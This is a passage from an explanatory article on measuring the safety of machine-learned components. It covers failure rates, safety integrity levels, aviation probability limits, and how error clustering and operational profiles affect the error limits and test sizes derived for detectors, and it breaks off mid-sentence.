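# Safety metrics for learned components: measuring the frequency and severity of errors beyond failure rates

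## What does a failure rate measure, and what goes wrong in a learned component?

Safety metrics for learned components measure how often these components go wrong and how severe their errors are. A learned component is a part of a machine that got its behaviour from data, together with the processing needed to use its outputs. One example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, plus the code that discards its low-scoring results. Cars, medical scanners, drones and robots now carry such components. Engineers have long rated the parts of dangerous machinery by their failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation, which was developed around hardware that breaks. A neural network can give a wrong output when nothing is broken, and this is much of the reason its safety is hard to measure.

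### Risk, and how a target reaches a part

Safety engineers treat safety as a matter of degree. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, which puts a rare reactor meltdown and a common car crash on the same scale. A system is safe when its risk is below a level that society tolerates. Severity is the amount of harm that an event causes or could cause. Standards differ on what counts as harm. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers only injury to people, while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also covers damage to property, animals and the environment.

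A hazard is a potential source of harm. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses a washing machine as an example. The turning drum and the water are hazards, and the hazardous event is somebody opening the door while the machine runs, which may result in a wet floor or crushed fingers. She therefore writes the risk of an event as its frequency times its consequence, where "consequence" covers the full range of possible outcomes.

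A hazard analysis lists such events and works back from a tolerable risk to a target for each part. Lundteigen's worked case is a pressurised tank in a process plant. The analysts expect the outlet valve to close unexpectedly about once a year, which lets pressure build up, and the plant tolerates an overpressure only once in 1,000 years. The protection must therefore cut the frequency by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve supplies a factor of 10, which leaves 100 for an electronic shutdown function:

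1 per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 per 1,000 years

So the shutdown function may fail at most once in every 100 times that the plant needs it. The multiplication holds only if the two protections fail independently. Severity was considered only at the start, when somebody chose 1,000 years as the acceptable interval between tank bursts, and every figure after that is a frequency. Leaving severity out of the later figures does little harm for a shutdown function, because each dangerous failure leads to the same overpressure.

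Aviation derives its best-known target in a similar way. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours and assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the objective equally among these conditions gives each a limit of one occurrence per billion hours.

### The failure rate of a relay

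A relay is an electrically operated switch. Its contacts spark slightly each time they separate, which pits the metal, and eventually they weld together and the switch no longer opens. No one can predict when a particular relay will fail, but the average over many relays is steady enough to measure. If a company runs 1,000 relays for 10,000 hours each and 20 fail, the failure rate is 20 failures in 10 million relay-hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The inverse is the mean time between failures, here 500,000 hours, or about 57 years. This figure describes how often failures occur across all the relays in service, even if no single relay lasts that long.

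The usual model assumes a constant failure rate, λ, so a working relay has the same chance of failing in the next hour whatever its age. The probability that it survives t hours is then e^(−λt), which gives this relay a 1.7% chance of failing within a year. The assumption is false for an ageing relay because wear raises the rate, but maintenance crews keep it roughly true by replacing relays before that happens.

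Estimating the failure rate λ requires a lot of field data. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, of 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. With 1,000 units in use, that takes 3.4 years, and a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the data.

A relay that stays closed for months and has to open only in an emergency should be measured by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it has already failed when it is needed, rather than by failures per hour. If it welds shut, nobody notices until the next test or emergency. With a test every τ hours, the probability averages about λτ/2. For a yearly test and the failure rate above, it is 0.009, or roughly one demand in 114. Testing twice a year halves it.

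### The target tables

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level has a range of tolerable dangerous failure rates, given per demand for functions that face less than one demand a year and per hour for functions that act more often or run all the time.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
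|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The tank's shutdown function, at exactly 1 in 100, is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen takes the stricter grade. She says some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate, though many railway signalling functions meet it. Only dangerous failures count. A relay that opens for no reason isn't counted because it leaves the tank safe, even though it stops the plant and costs money.

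If the relay from the last example made up a whole safety function, it would fall in the SIL 1 range when failures are measured per hour and in the SIL 2 range when they are measured per demand. The relay is the same in both cases. A SIL applies to a safety function in a particular kind of use, so a part has no SIL by itself.

Aviation grades a failure condition by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. A failure condition is a situation caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all braking on landing. The scale below comes from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe.

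| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less |

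Each step up in severity cuts the allowed probability by a factor of 100. The limits are orders of magnitude, and the FAA does not require a calculation for minor conditions. For the most severe conditions, it does not accept a calculation alone. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and the numbers supplement engineering judgement.

Car makers use a third scheme. Under ISO 26262, analysts grade a hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could keep control (Lohn, 2020, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*).

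### Failures at random and failures by design

A random hardware failure, such as a relay welding shut, comes from physical wear or disturbance and happens at an unpredictable time but at a measurable average rate. A systematic failure is built into the design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Lundteigen mentions shutdown valves whose springs are too weak. Such a valve may close in every routine test but stick at high pressure, whether it is new or old. Adding a second valve of the same design does not help, because both stick under the same conditions.

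Software does not wear, so all its failures are systematic. The authorities therefore ask for rigorous development of conventional software rather than a failure rate. Lohn quotes two standards on this point. The aviation software standard DO-178C rules out quantifying the likelihood of a software error as one would for random hardware failures. Under the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, historical data cannot supply the probability of failure for a single software function. The IEC (2010) catalogue of techniques for IEC 61508 has one annex on controlling random hardware failures and separate ones on avoiding systematic failures and on software. For example, the standard highly recommends automatic checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language for SIL 3 and SIL 4, but makes no recommendation for the two lower levels. The FAA also bases the required rigour of development on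 the severity of what could go wrong, because nobody can test every state of a complex system.

A label such as "SIL 3 software" therefore means that a team followed the SIL 3 requirements, not that anyone measured a failure rate below one per 10 million hours.

Rigorous development provides less assurance for a neural network than for conventional software, because it relies on checking a program against its specification. Lundteigen observes that a trained system's specification is implicit in its training data, and that nobody can review its code as they would review a conventional program. Standards bodies have therefore begun to write separate rules for AI. In the meantime, assurance has to rely more on measuring how the network performs.

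### One detector, one drive

A self-driving delivery van might detect pedestrians with a forward camera and a neural network trained on street images in which people had marked every pedestrian. For each new image, the network outputs boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a score between 0 and 1, and the van's code keeps the boxes that score above 0.5. This works all morning. At noon, the code keeps a box around a cardboard figure outside a shop, and the van brakes. At dusk, a man in a dark coat steps out from behind a parked lorry. The box around him scores 0.31, so the code drops it. The van doesn't slow down, and the man jumps back.

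Technicians who inspect the van that night find that the camera, cables, processor and memory all pass their tests. They run the recorded image through the network again and the score is 0.31 again, as it would be in every other van with the same software. By the definitions above, the miss was systematic. It would still have looked like bad luck to anyone in the street, because the only element of chance is when the next man in a dark coat will step out at dusk.

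ISO 21448, a companion to ISO 26262, calls this kind of shortfall a functional insufficiency. Its definition, which Koopman and Widen quote, covers gaps in the specification and limits of the technology. A triggering condition, here the dark coat in poor light, turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

The detector made an error, meaning that its output differed from the required output. The word "error" has several meanings in this field. In the tradition of dependability researcher Jean-Claude Laprie, a fault is a cause, an error is the faulty internal state it produces, and a failure follows when the system stops doing its job. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) follow Laprie in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, and warn that machine-learning theory uses the word differently, for a distance between the function that training produced and a better one. The FAA uses it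 for a person's mistake in the cockpit, the workshop or the design office. Below, "error" always means a wrong output, whether or not harm follows.

Misbehaviour is an action, or a course of actions, by the whole system that breaks a safety requirement even though nothing in the system is broken. The van misbehaved when it failed to slow down for the man. If the detector had missed him for a tenth of a second while he was on the pavement, there would have been an error but no misbehaviour. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus. It tracked the front half, ignored the rear half it had detected, and drove into the bus. They also describe a driving system that, until a recall, broke traffic law without producing any wrong output, because its makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

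Whether the miss at dusk counts against the detector depends on the van's operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is meant to work, such as road type, weather and light. If the ODD ends at sunset and the sun had set, the detector was being used outside its limits, and the fault was that the van was still on the road. A human driver can notice nightfall and stop. Koopman and Widen argue that without a driver, the system must by default enforce the ODD and respond safely when conditions change without warning.

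### Counting the errors

Suppose the makers now record a long series of drives inside an ODD that includes dusk, and people mark every pedestrian in the recordings by hand. The counts below are invented. A false negative is a pedestrian the detector missed, and a false positive is a box with no pedestrian in it.

| Light | Pedestrians present | Detected | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
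| Day | 900 | 891 | 9 | 30 |
| Dusk | 100 | 79 | 21 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 30 | 50 |

Recall is the share of the pedestrians present that the detector found, 970 out of 1,000, or 0.97. Precision is the share of its boxes that held a pedestrian, 970 out of 1,020, or 0.95. Lowering the score threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. With a threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the code would have kept the box around the man in the dark coat, but also more boxes around cardboard figures and lamp posts. These false detections can also cause crashes, because a van that brakes hard for nothing may get hit from behind.

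The overall recall of 0.97 is an average of 0.99 by day and 0.79 at dusk, and it leans towards the daytime figure only because nine pedestrians in ten appeared by day. How often each condition or input occurs in actual use is the operational profile. The ODD draws the boundary, and the profile gives the weights inside it. Put the same detector into a van that does evening deliveries and meets half its pedestrians at dusk, and the expected recall is

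0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.89

The share of pedestrians the detector misses has risen from 3% to 11%, although the network has not changed. A relay's failure rate also shifts with heat, damp and load, but its makers can usually list the conditions that matter. The conditions that matter for the detector might include coats, lorries, low sun, umbrellas and others nobody has thought of.

Recall is measured per pedestrian rather than per hour, so, like a probability of failure on demand, it must be converted before it can be compared with an hourly target. Lohn did this conversion for image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a whole picture. At ten images per second, a classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to stay within one failure per thousand hours, the loosest of the aviation limits. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) puts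 the error rate of the best classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at around 0.01, even when the right label only has to be among the network's top five. At ten images per second, that makes 360 errors an hour. This calculation counts every wrong label as a failure and every image as an independent trial, whereas the van's camera would have delivered dozens of nearly identical images of the man in the dark coat.

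## Why do failure rates fit learned components poorly?

Safety engineers give several reasons not to convert a classifier's error rate into errors per hour and look the result up in the SIL table. A trained model's errors are systematic, and its error rate changes with how people use it and with every retraining. Often no complete specification defines which outputs are wrong. Errors also differ in how much harm they can do, and they tend to cluster. Some of these objections have good replies.

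### The same image always gets the same answer

A relay that opened correctly this morning may weld shut this afternoon, but the van's detector cannot change in that way because its makers stopped training it before they installed it. According to *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), once a model stops learning, it answers a given input either always correctly or always wrongly. The result for that input seems not to depend on chance, so a failure probability would not apply.

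Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, replies that the chance lies in the inputs. Nobody knows which image the camera will take next, but over many drives some kinds of image are more common than others. Let Pr(x) be the probability that the next input is x, and let e(x) be 1 if the model answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. Pai defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σₓ e(x) · Pr(x)

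In words, the formula adds up the probabilities of meeting each input that the model gets wrong. The operational profile supplies Pr(x), so the result depends on the van's streets as much as on its network. In the invented counts for the van, the detector missed 21% of pedestrians at dusk. That figure is a share of the pedestrians, not the chance of a miss on any single image, because each image was certain to produce either a hit or a miss.

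Machine-learning researchers already had a name for this quantity. The generalisation error is a model's expected loss on new inputs from the conditions of use, where the loss is a number for how bad an answer is. Pai proves that the two are equal for a model that chooses between two answers, if every wrong answer has a loss of 1 and every right answer a loss of 0. Write Pr(x, y) for the probability that input x turns up and y is the correct answer to it. Then

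generalisation error = Σₓ Σᵧ e(x) · Pr(x, y)

= Σₓ e(x) · Σᵧ Pr(x, y)

= Σₓ e(x) · Pr(x)

= P(failure)

The first line is the definition of an expected loss. Since e(x) does not depend on y, it can move outside the inner sum, and adding Pr(x, y) over every possible y leaves Pr(x). The result is the definition of failure probability, so the two fields had separately defined the same thing. A safety engineer who needs a failure probability can therefore use existing methods for estimating generalisation error, such as testing on images kept out of the training set. The proof assumes that each input has exactly one right answer.

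Pai's probability is a long-run frequency, and a vehicle's actual record can differ from it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) makes this point about any estimate of a model's true error rate. If the van has a 3% chance of missing each pedestrian and the misses are independent, it has a 22% chance of missing no one in a shift with 50 pedestrians.

Some models can give different outputs for the same input. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Its failure probability has to average over those random choices as well as over the questions.

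### The figure changes with the use and with the model

A probability that depends on Pr(x) changes whenever Pr(x) does, as it did when the van moved to evening deliveries. Pai therefore treats a model's failure probability as constant only while the distribution of its inputs is stable. A figure measured in summer may be out of date by November. It may not be far off, though, since Lohn found that the accuracy of the networks he tested fell gradually as the inputs moved away from the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans.

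Retraining is harder to deal with. Salay and colleagues note that training can settle on a different solution even with the same training set, which makes it difficult to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. The new network may have the same overall error rate as the old one but miss different people. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability expires when the model changes, or when the data or software tools it draws on change.

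One can answer this objection by stating a rate for one version of the model in one operational profile, and treating each retraining as a repair. Engineers who repair a machine compare its failure rate before and after, and Pan and colleagues propose doing the same with a model. Their example uses the reports that companies testing self-driving cars must file in California. It covers 479 disengagements, occasions when a car left autonomous mode, from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. They divided each company's monthly count by the miles driven and fitted a trend. Cruise's rate fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Zoox's stayed flat.

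A rate of this kind can track a system across updates, but a fall in the rate does not show what caused it. A company could get the same fall by moving its cars to easier roads, which would change the profile without improving the software.

Frequent updates also limit how low a failure rate anyone can establish. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) puts the operating experience needed for SIL 4 at 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 vans, each driving ten hours a day, would take about 82 years to cover that. If the makers retrain the detector every month, the fleet drives only about 300,000 hours between updates.

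### Nobody has fully defined a pedestrian

Counting errors requires a definition of an error. This is easy for a relay, which has failed if it stays closed after receiving the command to open. ISO 26262 assumes that developers can define errors in software similarly, by writing a full specification. Salay and colleagues point out that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it contains only some of the inputs that will occur.

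They also doubt that anyone could write the missing specification. People seem to recognise things like pedestrians partly by rules and partly from examples, and the rules leave many cases unsettled. A man on a poster presumably isn't a pedestrian. It is less clear whether a child in a pram, a woman reflected in a shop window, or a mechanic whose legs stick out from under a parked car counts as one. Even when everyone agrees that a pedestrian is present, somebody must decide how closely a bounding box must fit to count as a detection.

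Salay and colleagues think that learned components fail in the same way as most other software. Whatever went wrong in training, the result is a wrong output for some input, and they see no need for a different failure analysis. The difficulty is knowing which outputs are wrong.

One reply is to let people decide case by case, as they did when they marked every pedestrian in the van's recordings. This works well for clear cases, but disagreement between labelers limits how low an error rate anyone can claim. If two careful people disagree about one box in 100, their labels can't support a claim that the detector errs once in 10,000. Partial rules help a little. Salay and colleagues suggest that if a pedestrian must be under nine feet tall, the code can reject any taller box. Such a rule catches only some of the false positives and none of the misses.

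Studies also define failure differently for whole vehicles, although agreement may be easier there. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) compares two studies of self-driving cars. One counts a disengagement as a failure, and the other counts an error in the car's perception system. Both definitions are clear, but they would give different rates for the same car on the same day. Disengagements are easy to count, but Pan and colleagues warn that they depend on human judgement. If the van drives towards the man at dusk and nobody takes over, there is no disengagement to record.

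### A count of errors is not a measure of danger

Hardware engineers can leave harmless failures out of a SIL calculation because the type of failure determines whether it is dangerous. A relay, for example, is dangerous if it sticks closed but safe if it sticks open. For a detector, the type of error does not determine the harm. Missing a man on the far pavement does no harm, but missing the same man ten metres in front of a van may kill him, and both errors are false negatives. A detector that misses 30 of 1,000 pedestrians has a recall of 0.97 whether those 30 are all behind railings or all in the road.

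Braband and Schäbe therefore reject a simple count of classification errors and want each error weighted by its importance, though they admit that this may be difficult for data as complex as images. Pan and colleagues likewise multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity. The crudest weighting assigns 1 to a dangerous error and 0 to a harmless one. Its one advantage over finer scales is that Pai's sum is still a probability, now of a dangerous error. With weights of 1 for a bruise and 1,000 for a death, the sum would be an expected amount of harm, for which the SIL table has no limit.

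Weighting also makes the data problem worse. Salay and colleagues observe that safety-critical cases are often rare, so a training set may contain too few of them. A test set collected the same way would also have too few, so the errors with the most weight would have the fewest examples.

### Thirty images of one man

Suppose the van gets a better detector, which is wrong on one image in 10,000. At ten images a second, the camera takes 36,000 images an hour, so the detector makes 3.6 errors an hour. SIL 1, the loosest grade, allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. The detector's error rate is 360,000 times that limit.

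The comparison is invalid even if all those errors are missed pedestrians, because successive images are not separate demands on the detector. When a man steps into the road and stays in view for three seconds, the camera takes 30 images of him, but the van needs to brake for him only once. Missing him in one image hardly matters if the detector finds him in the next, but missing him in all 30 is dangerous.

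How often that happens depends on how correlated the misses are. If they were independent, the probability would be (10⁻⁴)³⁰, or 10⁻¹²⁰, which is effectively zero. If they always came together, so that the detector missed a given person in every image or in none, the probability would be 10⁻⁴, or one person in 10,000. The error rate per image is one in 10,000 in both cases. With ten such encounters an hour, a detector whose misses always come together would overlook somebody completely about once in 1,000 hours. That is 3,600 times rarer than 3.6 an hour, but still 100 times the SIL 1 limit.

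In practice, misses tend to cluster. Braband and Schäbe explain that a classifier that gets one point wrong is likely to get neighbouring points wrong too, and two images taken a tenth of a second apart are close neighbours. Pai concedes that successive images are correlated and that a fixed network's outputs will therefore be correlated too. He nevertheless assumes independence when he sets requirements for an aircraft braking system, on the condition that later tests use realistic image sequences.

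Errors can also spread from one module of a system to another. In a simulation study led by Fenglian Pan, researchers injected errors into a car's object detection and its estimate of its own position. A model that treated the modules as independent fitted the results less well than one in which an error in one module made errors in the others more likely.

The California reports show uneven counts on a larger scale. If disengagements happened independently around a smooth trend, the monthly counts would scatter around it with a variance roughly equal to their mean. Pan and colleagues found about twice that variance for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. Allowing for the extra scatter raised the standard error to 1.6 points, and the fall was no longer distinguishable from no change. The extra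 scatter could come from bad months or from changes in the fleet or its routes.

The remedy is to count encounters instead of images and to treat a run of misses as one event. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) similarly proposes measuring an AI system's exposure in cycles of use instead of calendar time. Encounters can cluster too, for instance when the van spends a whole evening in fog, but they are much closer to separate demands than 30 images of one man are.

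### Who would use a failure rate?

Neither DO-178C nor MIL-STD-882E, both standards for conventional software, quantifies software failures. In a passage quoted by LDRA, a seller of software-testing tools, MIL-STD-882E explains that software is generally specific to its application. Its reliability therefore does not carry over from one use to another the way a relay's roughly does. The standard adds that an assessment of software risk cannot rely on severity and probability alone.

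These reasons apply less to a trained model than to an ordinary program. A well-made program may contain one fault that appears once in a million runs, so testers see almost no failures to count. They see many more when a detector misses three pedestrians in 100. Pai expects aviation regulators to require numerical targets for learned components, in addition to a rigorous process.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. She thinks the difficulty is greater for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

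Pai's definition answers the claim of infeasibility, at least for a fixed model with a known profile and clear right answers. Khlaaf's other point holds, because the van's makers cannot learn from a 3% miss rate that dark coats at dusk are the problem. They would have to look at the missed images. Her own scheme still uses frequencies, rating each hazard by its severity and probability. She gives one of her examples, a language model that produces biased text, a likelihood between one in 1,000 and one in ten, but does not say how to arrive at such a figure.

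Braband, of the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, propose giving the AI a share of the budget for dangerous random failures. They argue that machine learning is a form of statistics and its behaviour can be predicted only statistically, so it will contribute dangerous failures at some rate, and the safety calculation must include them. IEC 61508 advises against using AI for fault correction at SIL 2 and above, but they interpret this as a rule about systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault, not as a ban on AI in the control system itself.

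Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most one demand in ten, so they allot 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI. The AI's share must cover two kinds of error:

0.05 = α + 2γ

Here α is the probability that the classifier makes the dangerous error of labeling an object from the left group "right". The classifier has to learn the mean and spread of each group from a sample, and γ is the probability that a true value lies outside its estimated bounds. One possible split is 0.025 for α and 0.0125 for γ. Including γ is a useful precaution because it accounts for the limits of the AI's training data as well as its known mistakes.

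The calculation requires the measurements in each group to follow a normal distribution. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because nobody knows the true distribution of street images. They leave it as a research challenge to justify a safety claim for a classifier of points on a flat surface when the distribution is unknown. Until someone does this, they see two ways to use AI without a very demanding assessment. Either its errors must have no critical consequences, or a simpler conventional system with the required SIL must check its decisions and block the dangerous ones.

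Reliability engineers are the most willing to apply the old measures to learned components. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, propose applying failure rate and mean time between failures to AI. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, adds the bathtub curve, which describes equipment that fails often when new, seldom in mid-life and often again as it wears out. The curve fits a fixed network poorly because the network does not wear out. If the van's error rate climbs after five years, the cause will be a change in the streets it drives on or in its camera.

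Other researchers are more careful about the unit. Zheng and colleagues list failure rate, event rate and error rate as possible measures, but note that for many AI systems failure is not easily defined in terms of time. For example, a chatbot that writes code either completes the task or does not, so the hours between its mistakes mean little. Pan and colleagues set the strictest conditions for calling something a rate: a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and a record of exposure, such as miles driven or tasks attempted. A collection of incident reports does not qualify, however long it is, because nobody knows how much use produced the incidents.

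A deterministic component can still have a meaningful failure rate, provided that the rate refers to a stated operational profile. A rate that counts every wrong image equally is misleading when errors differ in their consequences or occur in clusters, but a rate of dangerous errors per encounter can avoid both problems. No failure rate is usable if people cannot agree which outputs are wrong, if nobody knows the operational profile, or if the profile or the model changes before there is enough experience to estimate the rate.

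## How is a system's safety target turned into an error limit for the model?

Counting dangerous errors per encounter is of little use without a limit on how many are acceptable. Safety analysts set limits for whole functions, such as warning a crew before their aircraft enters a closed taxiway, while machine-learning engineers measure a network's errors on single images. Pai connects the two for an aircraft emergency braking system, using the tolerable frequency of a missing alert to derive a maximum miss rate for the network and a number of test images.

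### From the aircraft to the image

The braking system looks for no-entry signs while the aircraft taxis. A camera films the ground ahead, a neural network searches each image for a sign, and a simple rule alerts the crew if the network finds one in enough images. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai's calculation covers only the alert. The pilots still have to look for signs themselves, so the alert matters only when something distracts them. The hazard analysis therefore rates a missing alert as a minor failure condition, for which the aviation limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

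Pai took this analysis from an earlier case study of the system. Its analysts allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed no-entry signs, a tenth of what the aircraft-level limit allows over an average four-hour flight. An aircraft passes two no-entry signs per flight on average, so they halved the figure to get a target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The detector may therefore fail to confirm the sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations with a no-entry sign ahead.

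By Pai's figures, an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels 46 metres in the three seconds a pilot may need to react, and another 20 metres while it brakes. The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves it about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to decide. The detector gets 12 images of each sign, and the rule confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, in any order. A sign therefore goes unconfirmed only if the network misses it in 7 or more images.

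Suppose the network misses the sign in any one image with probability p, independently of the other images. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, and

P(unconfirmed) = Σᵢ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the misses, and the other two factors give the probability of any one such pattern. For a network that misses the sign in 10% of images, the terms are:

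| Misses out of 12 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ | 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 9 to 12 | Sum of the last four terms | 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 5.02 × 10⁻⁵ |

The detector would leave about 5 signs in 100,000 unconfirmed, a quarter of what the target allows. That proportion would reach the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ if the network's failure probability, p, rose to about 0.124. Pai has proved that such a network's failure probability equals its generalisation error, so 0.124 is also the limit on the generalisation error. For testing, he sets a stricter limit of 0.1 on the miss rate, which means a recall of at least 0.9.

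The limit depends on both the target and the confirmation rule. The same formula gives a maximum miss rate of about 0.17 for a rule that needs only 5 detections and about 0.08 for one that needs 7. Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for a few false detections to trigger an alert. The earlier case study chose 5 detections and, using a different distribution, allowed a miss rate of 0.19. Under the binomial formula, that combination would fail on about 4 approaches in 10,000, twice the target.

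Pai also limits the share of misses within one set of 12 images to 0.187, which is the expected number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by 12. This is equivalent to 2.2 misses, so a set with three misses exceeds the limit. If the limit applied to every approach, a detector that exactly met the 10% requirement would exceed it about 11% of the time, even with independent misses, so it makes more sense as a warning level.

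Pai's calculation leaves out false positives. He assumes that nothing in view resembles a no-entry sign, and he concedes that omitting false positives and wrong labels makes his requirements more optimistic than they should be.

### How many test images?

A miss rate of 10% in a test does not prove a miss rate of 10% in use, because a different sample of images would have given a slightly different result. Pai handles this with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory. For n independent test images, the probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than ε is at most

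δ = 2e^(−2nε²)

which rearranges to

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ at 0.001, in keeping with the size of the safety target. The gap between the limit of 0.124 and the test requirement of 0.1 is 0.024, and he uses half of it as the tolerance ε, keeping the other half as a safety margin. With ε = 0.012,

n ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.6009 / 0.000288

which comes to 26,393 images. If the network misses the sign in no more than 10% of them, the testers can be 99.9% confident that its true miss rate is below 11.2%.

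That number is large mainly because of the chosen tolerance. Using the whole gap of 0.024 as the tolerance would require only 6,599 images, because doubling the tolerance divides the sample size by four. Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious because it holds for any distribution of the data. Pai notes that a normal approximation could give a smaller sample where its assumptions hold. At a miss rate of 10%, with the original tolerance and confidence, the approximation gives a sample of about 6,800 images.

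The samples must also be independent and represent actual use, which is harder to achieve. Twelve images of one sign taken within 1.2 seconds are not 12 independent samples. A cautious tester would use one image from each approach to a sign. At two signs per flight, 26,393 approaches would take about 13,200 flights, and those flights would have to match the mix of airports, seasons and weather in actual use.

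The inequality also requires that the engineers finish the network before they sample the images, which suits a test set. Pai suggests that the same procedure can size the training set, but training fits the network to those images, so its error rate on them is usually lower than on new images. A guarantee based on training images needs an extra allowance for this difference.

### When the misses come together

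The vote over 12 images allows a miss rate of 12% in a part that may fail only twice in 10,000 approaches. As long as the misses are independent, 7 of them in one approach are very unlikely, even for a mediocre network. A target 100 times stricter, 2 failures in a million approaches, would only halve the tolerable miss rate, to about 6%.

If the network misses a given sign in either all 12 images or none, the vote does not reduce the miss rate. A network with a 10% miss rate would then leave 10% of signs unconfirmed, which is 500 times the target.

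Real cases are likely to fall in between. Suppose that on one approach in 20 the sun is low behind the sign, and the network misses the sign in half the images. On the other 19 it misses the sign in 7.9% of images, which keeps the average at 10%. Misses are independent within each approach. The chance of 7 or more misses on a low-sun approach is 0.39. Since only one approach in 20 has low sun, these failures occur on about 1.9% of all approaches.

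| How the misses fall | Chance that a sign stays unconfirmed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| In half the images on one approach in 20, rarely on the others | 0.019 | 97 times |
| In all 12 images or none | 0.1 | 500 times |

In the low-sun case, the detector's results on two images of the same sign are only weakly correlated, at 0.09 on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the detector always succeeds or fails on both. That is enough to turn a detector that meets its target with a fourfold margin into one that falls short by a factor of almost 100. A test that measured only the overall miss rate would give the same 10% in all three cases.

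Pai concedes that successive images are correlated but defends the assumption of independence, arguing that it is used only to set the requirements. Testers must then check both the original target of 2 in 10,000 and the 10% miss rate on correlated images.

This answers the objection but makes the miss rate less useful. If testers have to check the target itself on whole approaches, the 10% figure is a design goal, and meeting it is not yet evidence of safety. Using the miss rate also saves little testing, because showing directly that the system meets the target, with 99.9% confidence, takes about 34,500 approaches without a failure, not many more than the 26,393 independent images.

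Pai also argues that the requirements are guaranteed to meet the target because he derived them from it mathematically. He treats random misses as a tolerable worst case, between a network that is always right and one that is always wrong. If the 10% requirement is the only one, the low-sun detector is a counterexample, because it meets that requirement but performs far worse than a network whose misses are random.

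Pai presents this reasoning as a rationale. He says that fully validating the method needs careful research design, and he leaves that validation to later work. His paper specifies a detector but does not test one.

### A sensor criterion and a bound from learning theory

Another way to set the limit comes from the makers of safety sensors, such as the scanners that stop a machine when somebody walks up to it. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, borrow a criterion from IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification for sensors that protect people. They see a resemblance between a sensor whose readings vary with its surroundings and a network whose outputs do the same. The criterion is

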